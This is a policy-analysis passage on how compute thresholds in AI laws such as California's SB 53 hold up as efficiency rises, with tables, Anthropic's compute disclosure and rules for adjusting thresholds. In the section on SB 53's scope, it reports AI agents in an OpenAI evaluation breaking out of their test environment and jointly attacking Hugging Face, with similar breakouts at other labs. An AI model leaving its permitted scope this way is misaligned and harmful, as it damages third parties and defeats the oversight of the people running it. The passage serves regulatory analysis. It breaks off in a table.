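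| Efficiency when compute growth falls to 1.3-fold | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute at crossing (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 6-fold | 227 |
| Unaffected, but only 3.5-fold to begin with | 3.5-fold | 55 |
| Research compute slows, staff keep growing | 2.5-fold | 23 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.4-fold | 5 |

The 3.5-fold rate is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of past efficiency growth, derived from their own model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so every figure in the last column is uncertain.

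*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence that many advances need little compute. It catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine used negligible compute because they were faster ways to carry out the same mathematics.

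A spending slowdown is far milder than such a cap, since developers would keep the chips they already have. But Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, and gives every improvement the same weight whether it saved 1% or 50%. The catalogue also omits reinforcement learning and closed developers' private methods. Among improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and a slowdown would then hurt algorithmic progress more than the historical record suggests.

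Some methods also pay off only in large runs, as in Davidson's example. A developer that spends 2.6 years between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 would miss any gains that appear only above that range, so a sixfold rate is probably too high for that developer even if the industry sustains it.

AI systems that do research work in the opposite direction. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model assumes AI-driven software research cannot speed itself up without more hardware. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic is closer to expecting that it can. According to IT之家, he thinks capabilities may improve faster as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If he is right, the supply of research labour could rise much faster than 1.6-fold a year, and the result would move back towards the top of the table.

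### Runs can slow while research does not

The recomputed figure of 5 depends on growth in training and experimental compute slowing together. Whitfill and colleagues include a more general equation that separates the two, and in it only experimental compute drives efficiency. If the compute for a developer's final training runs grows 1.3-fold a year while its experimental compute keeps growing fourfold, efficiency keeps improving at the old rate and the figure is 227 again.

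So the cause of a slowdown matters more for a threshold than its depth. The objection is strong when investors withdraw money, because a developer then has to cut experiments as well as final runs. It mostly fails when a developer decides that bigger runs are a poor use of its chips, because it can use them for experiments instead. In both cases, the regulator sees a training total that stays below the threshold.

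Their forecast deals with the first cause by converting the compute spending that OpenAI projected in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, into time horizons. In the forecast, AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

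The evidence for the relation between compute and time horizon is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly the same. A single straight-line relation between the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within model groups, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relation flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, delays are longer, and the week-long-task milestone slips by seven years instead of two.

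Under this forecast, dangerous capabilities would arrive later, which gives the regulator more time. That is not enough reason to relax if the threshold sits above most training runs, because without a duty to notify, the regulator may not learn what developers below the threshold do in that time.

### How long can runs keep growing fourfold?

Growth in training compute will probably slow somewhat even if investors stay enthusiastic, because part of it has come from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to this.

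Training runs can usefully lengthen only up to a point. Instead of starting a two-year run now, a developer could wait, buy better chips, use better methods, and finish a stronger model by the same date. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months would produce a weaker model than a shorter run started later. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029).

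Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. In the twelve-developer example, two years at 3.2-fold growth would put seven developers above 10^26 instead of eight. The efficient developer would cross the threshold after about seven months, with 6 times its starting effective compute. The duration limit alone would therefore not greatly weaken a threshold.

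The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Leading developers can expand their computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks others hold most AI compute, so leading developers have room to do this, but it expects the top companies to hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production.

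| Yearly growth in training compute | Possible cause | Developers above 10^26 after two years | Above 10^25 | Efficient developer crosses 10^26 after | Effective compute at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Past trend continues | 8 | 11 | 0.5 years | 5 times |
| 2.5-fold | Runs stop lengthening, leaders' share of chips stops rising | 6 | 10 | 0.8 years | 8 times |
| 1.3-fold | Budgets stop rising | 5 | 8 | 2.6 years | 227 times |

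The last column assumes sixfold efficiency growth throughout. Most of the damage is in the bottom row, so a regulator can tolerate a moderate slowdown but should plan for a severe one. If budgets froze, developers might also extend runs past the usual time limit. Epoch AI notes that longer runs make more sense when developers expect investment or technical progress to slow. If runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year while chips improved 1.3-fold, training compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and the efficient developer would cross the threshold after 14 months with about 16 times its starting effective compute.

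### The two phases of an overshoot

In an overshoot, spending grows faster than lawmakers assumed, and more developers cross the threshold as their budgets rise. If the boom ends in disappointment, the data centres remain, and their owners have to rent them out for whatever they can get. The low prices then let smaller firms train models above the threshold, even as the leading developers cut back.

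The delay between ordering capacity and receiving it makes a surplus more likely. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so capacity ordered at the height of a boom can arrive after demand has started to fall.

The twelve developers can illustrate both phases. In the first year, every developer's run grows eightfold. Then the four largest developers cut their training budgets by three-quarters, the other eight keep theirs unchanged, and the price of compute halves. As a result, the four largest developers' runs shrink by half, while the other eight developers' runs double in size.

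| Stage | Largest run (FLOP) | Developers above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 × 10^27 | 4 | 7 |
| After the boom | 8 × 10^27 | 7 | 10 |
| After the leaders cut back | 4 × 10^27 | 8 | 11 |

The number of regulated developers keeps rising while the frontier shrinks. In practice, the second phase would probably add more than one developer, because the real industry has far more small developers than the twelve in this ladder. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, halving the price would cut the cost of a 10^26 run to about $125 million.

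A regulator concerned with its caseload would be under most pressure after the boom, when the newly covered companies are small, with little compliance experience and perhaps no lawyers on staff. If it raised the threshold to exclude them, a regulator concerned with capability would object, because cheap compute and two more years of improvements in methods could make those companies' models stronger than the leaders' models were at the start.

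Surplus capacity also makes experiments cheaper. After a bust, the leading developers might train fewer large models and use idle chips for research. Training runs would then stop growing while efficiency kept improving, as in the spending slowdown, where a fixed threshold works worst.

### Which path is under way

By late 2026, spending looked like the first phase of an overshoot. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies' guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, and they expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but its demand had not fallen.

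These totals fit the chip data. If companies spend 84% more and each dollar buys 49% more performance, new capacity grows about 2.7-fold, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold. The match is rough because the four companies also spend on buildings and things other than AI.

The same accounts show the strain. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google alone had $924 billion in commitments for future purchases such as capacity, inventory and energy. Commitments of that size can turn a boom into a surplus, because much of the capacity will arrive whether or not customers want it.

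Analysts expect spending by the large cloud companies to stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts it at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, with no real growth from then until 2030. A threshold meant to last until the end of the decade should therefore be tested against a plateau. However, such spending forecasts have recently been too low, as the revisions to 2026 guidance show.

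There is no sign yet of the second phase. A glut would lower rents, especially for older chips. In mid-October 2026, the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Clark's estimate of $7 million for a 10^25 run assumed $2 an hour. At $2.74, the same run costs about $9.5 million, so the threshold has become more expensive to reach on that chip.

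Rents for newer chips were mixed in late November. In one week, the implied rent of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports. Rents for the older H100 also rose that week. A single week is weak evidence, but rising rents on older chips would be hard to reconcile with widespread surplus capacity.

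It is harder to tell how fast training runs are growing. Epoch AI still estimates that their compute grows 5-fold a year and their cost 3.5-fold. But it fits that compute trend to the largest models since 2020, so a slowdown in the last year or so would barely change it. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests that at least one leading company's typical runs have grown far more slowly than its spending. In response, Nesov cut the estimate for Anthropic's next large run to a quarter of its earlier size.

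Anthropic has also slowed down by choice. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of only about 1.17 in six weeks, so the delay itself hardly matters for a threshold. A legal limit could matter more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes pacing the frontier and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. If such a law restricted training runs but not research, it would produce the kind of divergence for which a fixed threshold works worst.

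The evidence from late 2026 thus combines fast growth in spending with apparently slow growth in the training runs that thresholds count, at least at Anthropic. The objection about efficiency therefore has less force in the stress test than it would in a funding crisis. Much of Anthropic's fast-growing compute spending pays for serving customers, but there is no sign that its researchers were short of chips. IT之家 reports that McCandlish publicly said many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute alone, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. By that account, Anthropic resembles the efficient developer in the example.

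A regulator setting a threshold now should give most weight to the rows in which efficiency keeps rising while training compute grows slowly, and use the proportional slowdown only when budgets fall. Rents on older chips and cuts in capital-spending guidance are public and would be early signs of falling budgets. The split of compute between experiments and final runs would be even more informative, but outsiders rarely see it, so the regulator would have to request it from developers.

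## Capable models that fall below the threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold needs to know how long a given capability will stay above it, which depends on how quickly the training compute needed for that capability falls. Estimates of this decline range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, largely because they measure different things under the same name.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

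The older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results showing how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, then fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as a bigger model and more data. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of a little under threefold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

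Those data end before developers began training models to reason, and a text-prediction score misses most of what post-training adds. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark results instead. A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. To link many benchmarks together, they placed models and tests on one scale:

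**expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Comparing the capability scores with training compute gave the estimate of about sixfold a year.

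The highest figures come from measuring how much less compute later developers need to match an earlier leader. Analysts choose a score, list each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and fit a line through the falling compute totals. For models from March 2023 to September 2025, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and an average of ten benchmarks as the score, the median fall is about 16-fold a year and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

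| Estimate | Yearly fall | Compute after one year for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Linked benchmarks, December 2025 | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Catch-up, median | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

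The catch-up estimates are unreliable. They imply that the compute needed to reach a score of 20 falls about 9-fold a year, compared with 210-fold for a score of 25 and about 30,000-fold for a score of 45. A real trend would not vary this much, and the last figure is based on six models. Two of the starting points, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, probably used a lot of compute for their capabilities, which made it easier for later models to match them with less. Dropping both lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but barely changes the median. The data also exclude closed models without reliable compute estimates, some of which may have reached the same scores earlier with less compute.

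Benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is, because newer developers may have tuned their models to the tests or trained on leaked questions. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, and the training total does not include the compute used for that reasoning.

### Why the estimates differ

Catching up is easier than leading because a developer that follows knows the capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. The sixteenfold figure includes all of that help. Efficiency at the frontier, by contrast, is how much further better methods take a leader with the same compute, when there is no stronger model to learn from. Nobody can observe this directly, since it would mean training a model of today's size with the methods of several years ago.

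Some methods help only in large training runs, so Davidson infers that the measured rate of progress also depends on how researchers measure it. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, which would keep the distortion small. A comparison across a decade is more prone to this distortion because runs grew enormously over that time.

Some objections to the catch-up figures matter less for a threshold. Distillation and long reasoning may be a poor guide to whether algorithms have improved, but they let a developer offer a capable model while staying below the threshold. The objection about leaked test questions still applies, because leaks raise a model's scores without making it more capable. A regulator whose threshold is meant to track capability should therefore plan for catch-up of between 6-fold and 16-fold a year. The 3-fold figure is too slow for this purpose,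 and the 60-fold figure depends too much on a few unusual models.

Even these rates may be out of date, because all of them come from models released in 2025 or earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The figures record each model's prediction error, before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better methods could explain this, but so could bigger runs or training data that more closely resemble the test sample. The faster trend also covers less than a year. The figures therefore don't give a new estimate of efficiency, but they are a reason to make one soon.

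### Old capabilities spread while leaders reach new ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The **access effect** lets more developers train a model with a given level of capability. The **performance effect** lets every developer, including the richest, train a better model with the same resources.

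Suppose a leader trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 2 × 10^25. Their budgets stay fixed, both have the same methods, and efficiency rises sixfold a year. After 15 months, the follower can match the leader's original model. By then the leader has moved on to a model that would once have taken 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the gap between them is still tenfold.

A threshold of 10^26 covers the leader and excludes the follower throughout, so it fully meets the aim of regulating the leading models. It failed to meet the aim of regulating a capability after 15 months, when a model below the threshold had the ability that had justified the rule.

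Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore argue that it matters most for the developers with the most compute to test their models and share what they find, because they tend to discover new capabilities first. Governments can use the time before others catch up, 15 months in the example, to prepare defences. That time would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret, and shorter if the follower could train on the leader's outputs. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, says open models are only months behind the closed frontier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

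The argument supports a compute threshold only while the leading developers' training runs exceed it. The policy allows for small models that match last year's frontier capabilities, but a frontier model trained with less compute than the threshold is a much bigger problem because the government also loses its early warning.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "considerably less". Kaplan also released Anthropic's loss curve. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's loss figures the month before and suggested that laboratories use such measures to pace their work.

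Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, which rules out the most obvious way they could understate training compute. Reinforcement learning also counts toward SB 53's threshold, so in this respect it is fair to compare the totals with it.

Anthropic left several things open:

- **The totals.** It gave a ceiling for most models but no figure for any of them, so "considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. The first is above the EU threshold and the second is below it.
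- **The exceptions.** Anthropic did not name any models above 10^26. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov adds Opus 5.5 to the likely candidates, alongside Mythos and Fable.
- **Shared foundations.** Nesov suspects that Anthropic keeps training an existing model and releases the results under new version numbers. A legal total would have to include the earlier training, and Anthropic has not said whether its figures do.
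- **Help from other models.** If a Claude model learned from the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training may be outside the total.

Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, on about 50,000 H100 chips running in a fast 8-bit format. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used half as many chips and a 16-bit format, which runs at half the speed. These changes cut the estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25. The new estimate shows what kind of figure would fit Anthropic's statement, but it deserves little weight otherwise, because it comes from a forum and Nesov had just revised it fourfold.

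If it is roughly right, the performance effect works differently from the simple example. Anthropic had the money for much larger runs, but it improved its methods and released better models while keeping most of them below 10^26. Some of these smaller models may still get part of their ability from bigger ones. If so, a threshold set above the smaller models would at least cover the bigger ones, but a law that attaches its duties to each model separately, as SB 53 largely does, would not cover the smaller models derived from them.

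backslashN drew a broader conclusion, that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would have developers share their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

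Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed since then triple what each operation achieves, matching it would still take 10^26. On those guesses, the reply is sound for late 2026. But if efficiency then improved sixfold a year, matching it would take only 1.7 × 10^25 by late 2027.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

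The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like a direct test of the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on unreleased models. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to the evaluation.

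California received no mandatory report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He could have meant either of two requirements, that the event involve a frontier model, which depends on the 10^26 compute line, or that it be a "critical safety incident". SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in. The harm was also far below the law's catastrophic scale. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. The exemption for tests might not have protected OpenAI, because it had designed its test to produce hacking, not an escape. But the state would still have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially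 raised the risk of a catastrophe. Snow's statement suggests that the state did not read the clause so broadly.

The compute threshold may also have excluded the OpenAI models involved in the break-in. Their training compute is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were legally frontier models. For a model still in training, the answer might change from one month to the next. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold, but he works for a competitor and has no evident access to OpenAI's totals.

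The proposed remedies are better evidence of what went wrong, and they mostly concern the definition of a critical safety incident. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to examine a wider definition that would include loss of control and cover the incidents large frontier developers had recently reported. The order did not ask for a new compute figure. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to reach frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. These proposals suggest that neither the state nor OpenAI saw the compute figure as the main obstacle.

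The definition alone was therefore enough to keep the break-in out of scope, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it. The table shows when each correction would have brought the break-in into scope, assuming that a wider definition covers a loss of control without injury.

| Training compute of the models (FLOP) | Current law | Wider definition only | Threshold of 10^25 only | Both changes |
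|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Below 10^25 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Lowering the threshold alone doesn't help in any of these cases. Widening the definition alone helps only if the models were above 10^26, which is unlikely to be true across the industry. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. Because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26, it could have such an incident under a wider definition and still have no duty to report it.

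Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, blames the veto. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports his view that the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 figure, plus a cost test. It defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured, for example when a model acted autonomously without a user's request. It would probably have covered the break-in, but only if the models were above its compute and cost tests.

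Late in the process, legislators limited some of SB 53's incident types to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Yet the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe timely incident reports as essential for informing public authorities of emerging risks. An attack that 700 agents joined without physically hurting anyone is a fairly clear example of such a risk.

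The gap is especially damaging to a law like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards in return for evidence that the state can check and use for later rules. In this case, the evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and from outside investigators. Under a reporting duty, a large developer that stayed silent would have risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

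### What scope California's report recommends

The Government Operations Agency responded to the executive order in November 2026 with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report's recommendations are broader than the order. Governor Newsom had asked about audits of "large frontier developers" and a shutdown switch for "frontier models", both of which depend on the 10^26 threshold. According to the governor, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment.

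Taken literally, this would mean that the baseline standards no longer apply only above a compute threshold. A company with a capable model trained on 10^25 FLOP would have to meet them, and so would a start-up that adapts a small open model for customer service. Legislators are unlikely to want identical testing for both, so they would probably need a way to sort companies within the law, and they could use training compute again for that.

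The agency also recommends wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The wording of the incident-reporting rules will matter a great deal, because a bill that expands the list of incidents but still requires each one to involve a "frontier model" will fix only the top row of the table.

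None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any bill. Independent testing also needs qualified testers, and the executive order gives the agency until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and application procedures for becoming one.

### Would a lower threshold have caught these models?

Together, Anthropic's disclosure and the break-in do not show that compute thresholds have failed. The break-in adds little evidence, because SB 53 would have missed it at any compute figure. The disclosure is stronger evidence, but it shows only that 10^26 was too high to catch most of one leading company's models in 2026. It does not show whether 10^25, the figure Anthropic now proposes, would have caught them.

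A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have caught the most important Claude models. If Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 series is roughly correct, those models used about seven times that much compute. The EU already uses this threshold, so a Claude model in that range is presumed to pose systemic risk when Anthropic sells it in Europe, while the same model falls outside California's law. But Anthropic did not specify how much "considerably less" is, and some of its smaller models may be below both thresholds.

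The drawback of the lower figure is that it would cover more companies, according to Epoch AI's counts. In California, the burden would be modest for newly covered companies below the revenue test, because they would have only the lighter duties.

How long the correction lasts depends on the aim. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, another developer could match a model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations using only 10^25 operations about 13 months after its release. At the catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, that would take about nine months, roughly the time California would need to put a new figure into force. For a legislature with the capability aim, a single cut to 10^25 would then be nearly out of date when it took effect.

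If the aim is to cover the leading models, the same threshold could last for years. It would keep working as long as the leading developers' own training runs stayed above 10^25 FLOP, however little compute others needed to reproduce their older models. Whether the runs stay that large depends on how the leaders use their efficiency gains. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect large investors to use them to build better models, and nothing in Anthropic's disclosure contradicts that. The threshold could stop working if the leaders' best models needed less compute each year. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a trend, because the published estimates of Claude's training compute were too high.

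Regulators can settle much of this without new research. Each year, the European Commission could use the totals developers report to it to publish how far above 10^25 the most capable models are, without naming them. California could ask its large frontier developers for the totals of all their released models, including those below 10^26. A lower threshold would stay useful for a while if the best models cluster around 7 × 10^25, but lowering it once will not be enough if several are already near 10^25.

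## Rules for moving a threshold over time

A legislature that cut its threshold to 10^25 today to track a given capability would need to cut it again in about a year. It could pass a new amendment each time or adopt a rule that moves the threshold. The table compares five ways of doing this, where t is the number of years since the law took effect.

| Rule | Threshold after t years | Data needed | Who could manipulate it | When a developer can know its status |
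|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The figure the regulator last adopted | Whatever the regulator chooses to consider | Companies and governments that lobby the regulator | Before training, unless the figure changes during the run |
| Fixed schedule | Starting figure × g^t, with g written into the law | None after the law passes | Whoever influences the original forecast | Years ahead |
| Frontier-linked | Fixed fraction × largest run to date | Training compute of the largest run | The developer with the largest run | Before training, if the regulator announces the figure in advance |
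| Efficiency-adjusted | Starting figure ÷ growth in algorithmic efficiency | Test scores and compute totals for many models | Developers that tune models to the tests or hide their totals | Before training, if the regulator announces the figure in advance |
| Cost floor | Dollar amount × operations per dollar | Chip rents and the share of peak speed achieved | Developers that estimate their own costs | Before training, if the law uses prices at the start of the run |

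### The twelve developers again

The twelve-developer example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Each version below starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which covers four developers, and runs for two years. The schedule raises the threshold fourfold a year. The cost floor is $250 million, which buys about 10^26 operations under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions. Operations per dollar grow 1.3-fold a year.

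| Rule | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Developers covered, fast growth | Developers covered, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion, no amendment | 10^26 | 8 | 5 |
| Schedule, rising 4-fold a year | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 | 1 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10^27 (fast) or 1.7 × 10^26 (slow) | 4 | 4 |
| Falling 6-fold a year with efficiency | 2.8 × 10^24 | 12 | 10 |
| $250 million cost floor | 1.7 × 10^26 | 7 | 4 |

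The frontier-linked threshold covers four developers on either path, so it suits a regulator with a small staff and no reliable spending forecast. The efficiency-adjusted threshold covers nearly every developer on both paths. This is the intended result, because by then even the small developers can build what only the leaders could build at the start.

### Discretion and schedules

A regulator with discretion can consider anything, including evidence about harm that no formula contains. It can also do nothing, and so far neither the EU nor California has changed its threshold. The people who ask for a change are mostly those who already bear the costs. For example, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, presents California's yearly review as a response to "scope creep", meaning that more developers may cross the threshold as computing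 improves. That concern is a reason to raise the threshold, although the statute allows a change in either direction.

In the United States, a federal agency could update the definition of a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. If states followed that definition, one agency would handle updates instead of several legislatures. The think tank also reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, uses the same 10^26 figure as the state laws.

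With a schedule, developers know the threshold years ahead and nobody can lobby over each step, but the law depends on an old forecast. Suppose that in February 2025 a legislature had set its threshold at one-tenth of Grok-3's training compute, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and scheduled it to rise 4.6-fold a year to match the historical trend. By December 2026 the threshold would have reached about 7.5 × 10^26. The largest known run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, so the law would have covered no new model with a public compute estimate. A frontier-linked threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest known run, would have been 5 × 10^25.

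A schedule that lowers the threshold could fail in the opposite way, by covering small developers before they have the capability in question. Rising and falling schedules both need an expiry date or a way for the regulator to suspend them.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. They forecast a steady median of 14 to 16 covered models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The interval is wide partly because the industry's future concentration is uncertain.

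The twelve-developer example makes the rule look steadier than it is because every developer grows at the same rate. If the leader alone increased its run tenfold, to 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the other eleven developers would all fall below it, even though their models would be just as capable as before.

The rule also misses efficient developers. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 operations, so the threshold is 10^26, and a rival trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations using methods twelve times as efficient. The rival's effective compute, relative to the leader's methods, is about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, so its model is at least as good as the leader's, but the law does not cover it.

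If efficiency rises sixfold a year, 17 months of progress would produce a twelvefold advantage. The largest run to date can easily be that old, since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 17 months before December 2026.

This is a practical problem because Claude models have advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. With Grok 4 as the reference, a Claude model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, Vladimir Nesov's rough estimate, would be above the threshold. If another company then finished a run of 10^27 operations, the threshold would double and the same Claude model would fall below it.

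Lowering the threshold to one-hundredth of the largest run would catch the efficient rival, and it would cover seven of the twelve developers instead of four, again on either spending path. A regulator that worries about efficient developers can therefore use a smaller fraction and take on a fairly predictable number of extra cases.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. The leading developer can raise the threshold for everyone with one very large run, and might exempt its own smaller models from regulation by doing so. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.5 billion on Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, but overstating the compute used in a real run costs nothing. Regulators, who usually check for underreported compute, would also have to check whether the leader had overreported it.

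Publishing the threshold would also reveal the leader's confidential total, because anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. A regulator could reduce both problems by using the third-largest developer's run as the reference. In the twelve-developer example, that run is 2.5 × 10^26, and 40% of it gives the same starting threshold of 10^26. No single developer could move the figure far by inflating its own run, and rounding would hide the exact total.

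Developers also need to know the figure before they train. If the regulator doesn't announce it in advance, a company could start a run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor completed a larger run. But a figure set once a year will be out of date by the end of that year. If the largest run grows fourfold over the year, a threshold that began at one-tenth of it ends at one-fortieth and covers six of the twelve developers.

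### Lowering the threshold as methods improve

An efficiency-adjusted threshold avoids some of the problems with writing effective compute into law. Developers still count ordinary operations, and only the regulator has to estimate efficiency, which it does once a year for the whole industry without inspecting each company's private methods.

The regulator still has to choose a rate, and the published estimates differ widely. The next table applies three of them to a starting threshold of 10^26. The costs are based on Denain and Wu's middle assumptions and on chips becoming 1.3 times cheaper each year.

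| Assumed yearly fall | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | Developers covered, fast growth | Developers covered, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million | 11 | 8 |
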